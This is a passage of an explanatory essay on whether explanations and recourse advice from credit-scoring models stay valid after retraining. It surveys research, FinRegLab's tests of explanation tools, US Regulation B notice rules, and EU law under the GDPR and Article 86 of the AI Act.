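Even advice to change the causes of an outcome can stop working once the model is retrained on people who followed it. In one example constructed by König and colleagues, 55% of people with a degree are qualified. The model rejects a group of people without one, none of whom is qualified, and they are advised to get a degree. Only 18% of them become qualified by doing so, because they tend to lack an ability that the model can't observe. If they make up 20% of the new training data, the share of qualified people among those with a degree falls to 43%, and the retrained model rejects everyone who has one. König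 and colleagues prove that this can't happen under certain assumptions about the unobserved influences. In their other simulations, improvement-focused recourse kept its acceptance rate even where those assumptions failed.

These results limit how much applicants can rely on agreement between models. Every good model might score applicants higher for having a registered telephone, because the pattern in the old records was real, and ElliCE could then recommend registering one with a full guarantee. For advice that many people will follow, the lender needs to know what causes repayment, and a Rashomon set learned from past records doesn't contain that information.

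### Tests of explanation tools for lenders

Most of this evidence comes from small public datasets and methods that researchers wrote themselves, but lenders can also buy explanation tools. FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school to evaluate explanation tools. Their report, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), covers products from seven companies, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, and several open-source tools.

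According to FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a lender must be able to identify reliably what drives a model's prediction for one applicant, its predictions for groups such as minorities, and its behaviour overall. A tool that explains one of these well may explain another badly. FinRegLab studied whether and when such tools help lenders manage their models as the law requires. It concludes that the tools are promising and that guidance from regulators could encourage more consistent and responsible use.

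That conclusion allows for a lot of disagreement between tools. To measure the disagreement, an auditor could run each tool on the same model and the same refused applicants, and count how often the tools name the same main reasons. The auditor should also change the features that each tool names and check whether the score rises, because tools can agree by chance or share a mistake.

A shorter paper from the project, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, reports that automated tools can improve fairness by searching through alternative models for less discriminatory ones. This is a good use of the Rashomon effect, but when a lender switches to a fairer model, some of the advice it has already sent applicants may no longer be right.

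### What US lenders must tell refused applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require American lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them they can request those reasons. Telling an applicant "You did not reach the required score" is not enough. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* explains that the notice must indicate the principal reasons and accurately describe the features the lender considered, but need not state how or why a feature counted against the applicant. A lender could therefore write "length of employment" without adding that two years was too short.

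The rule mainly requires the lender to be accurate about the model it used. An applicant can also use the notice to look for an error in her data if a reason doesn't fit her circumstances. But the rule doesn't require the lender to tell her how to get the loan next time, or to give reasons that will still hold after the model is retrained.

The official commentary on Regulation B comes closest to addressing robustness where it describes how a lender may choose the reasons it gives an applicant. The lender can compare her with all applicants, or with those who scored at or just above the required score, and name the features on which she lost the most points. It can also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to one of these.

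The two comparisons can give different answers. Compared with all applicants, the refused woman lost 20 points for income, 16 for years in the job and 6 for debt. Suppose people who just reach 50 points earn £32,000, owe £10,000 and have four years in the job on average. Compared with them, she lost 8 points for years in the job, 6 for debt and 4 for income. A lender that gives two reasons could acceptably name either income and years in the job, or years in the job and debt. The commentary thus requires a limited kind of method agreement, in which an explanation must agree with either of two reference methods that may disagree with each other. SHAP would qualify on the lender's formula because it exactly reproduces the comparison with all applicants.

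The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, said under its former director, Rohit Chopra, that these duties apply to complex models too. The Financial Brand's *Banks* quotes him as saying, "There is no special exemption for artificial intelligence." The CFPB also warned lenders not to tick a standard reason from a sample form if it misrepresents the real one. In May 2025 the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents, so its earlier guidance on AI may no longer stand. The duty to give accurate reasons doesn't depend on that guidance, because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

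### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

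The ruling's words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that merely sounds plausible. The explanation must also be clear enough for the person to challenge the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the applicant how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. But "would have led" concerns the decision already made, so the lender could satisfy the ruling by telling the applicant that she would have been approved with £6,000 less debt, and then refuse her under a new model after she had paid off that amount.

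Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and rely on certain high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing the creditworthiness of individuals. The right can apply even if a loan officer makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The article emphasizes usefulness to the person, but an explanation that misdescribed the system's role would hardly be meaningful.

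Article 86 of the EU AI Act doesn't require similar explanations for similar people, or the same explanation from different models or methods. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust to errors and faults, but a model can be robust in this sense while its explanations vary.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so its original date may still hold.

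### What lenders could observe

In the recourse experiments described here, researchers edited numbers in a file and ran a second model on the edited data to get its decision. None of the experiments followed real applicants who received advice, acted on it and applied again. A lender that kept its letters, its old models and all later applications could count how many people followed the advice and how many of them then got the loan.

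Such a count would still be hard to interpret. People who manage to pay off £6,000 may differ from those who don't, so a high approval rate among them wouldn't show that the advice was good. Others never reapply, and the lender wouldn't know whether they had found the advice impossible to follow or had borrowed elsewhere.

The lender could avoid part of this problem by repeating Upadhyay and colleagues' test on its own records. Before each update, it could take every letter from the past year, change the applicant's file as the letter advised, and run the new model on the changed file. If the new model refused 30% of these applicants, the lender would know before any of them reapplied, and could warn them or honour the old advice.

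Outsiders can do very little of this. An applicant sees only her own letter. Researchers who collected many letters could find vague or inconsistent reasons, but they couldn't check whether the reasons were faithful without access to the model. A regulator may be able to demand the model and the records, but its findings often stay confidential. Researchers therefore keep using the same public data, such as German Credit, which is old enough that its loans are in Deutsche Marks.
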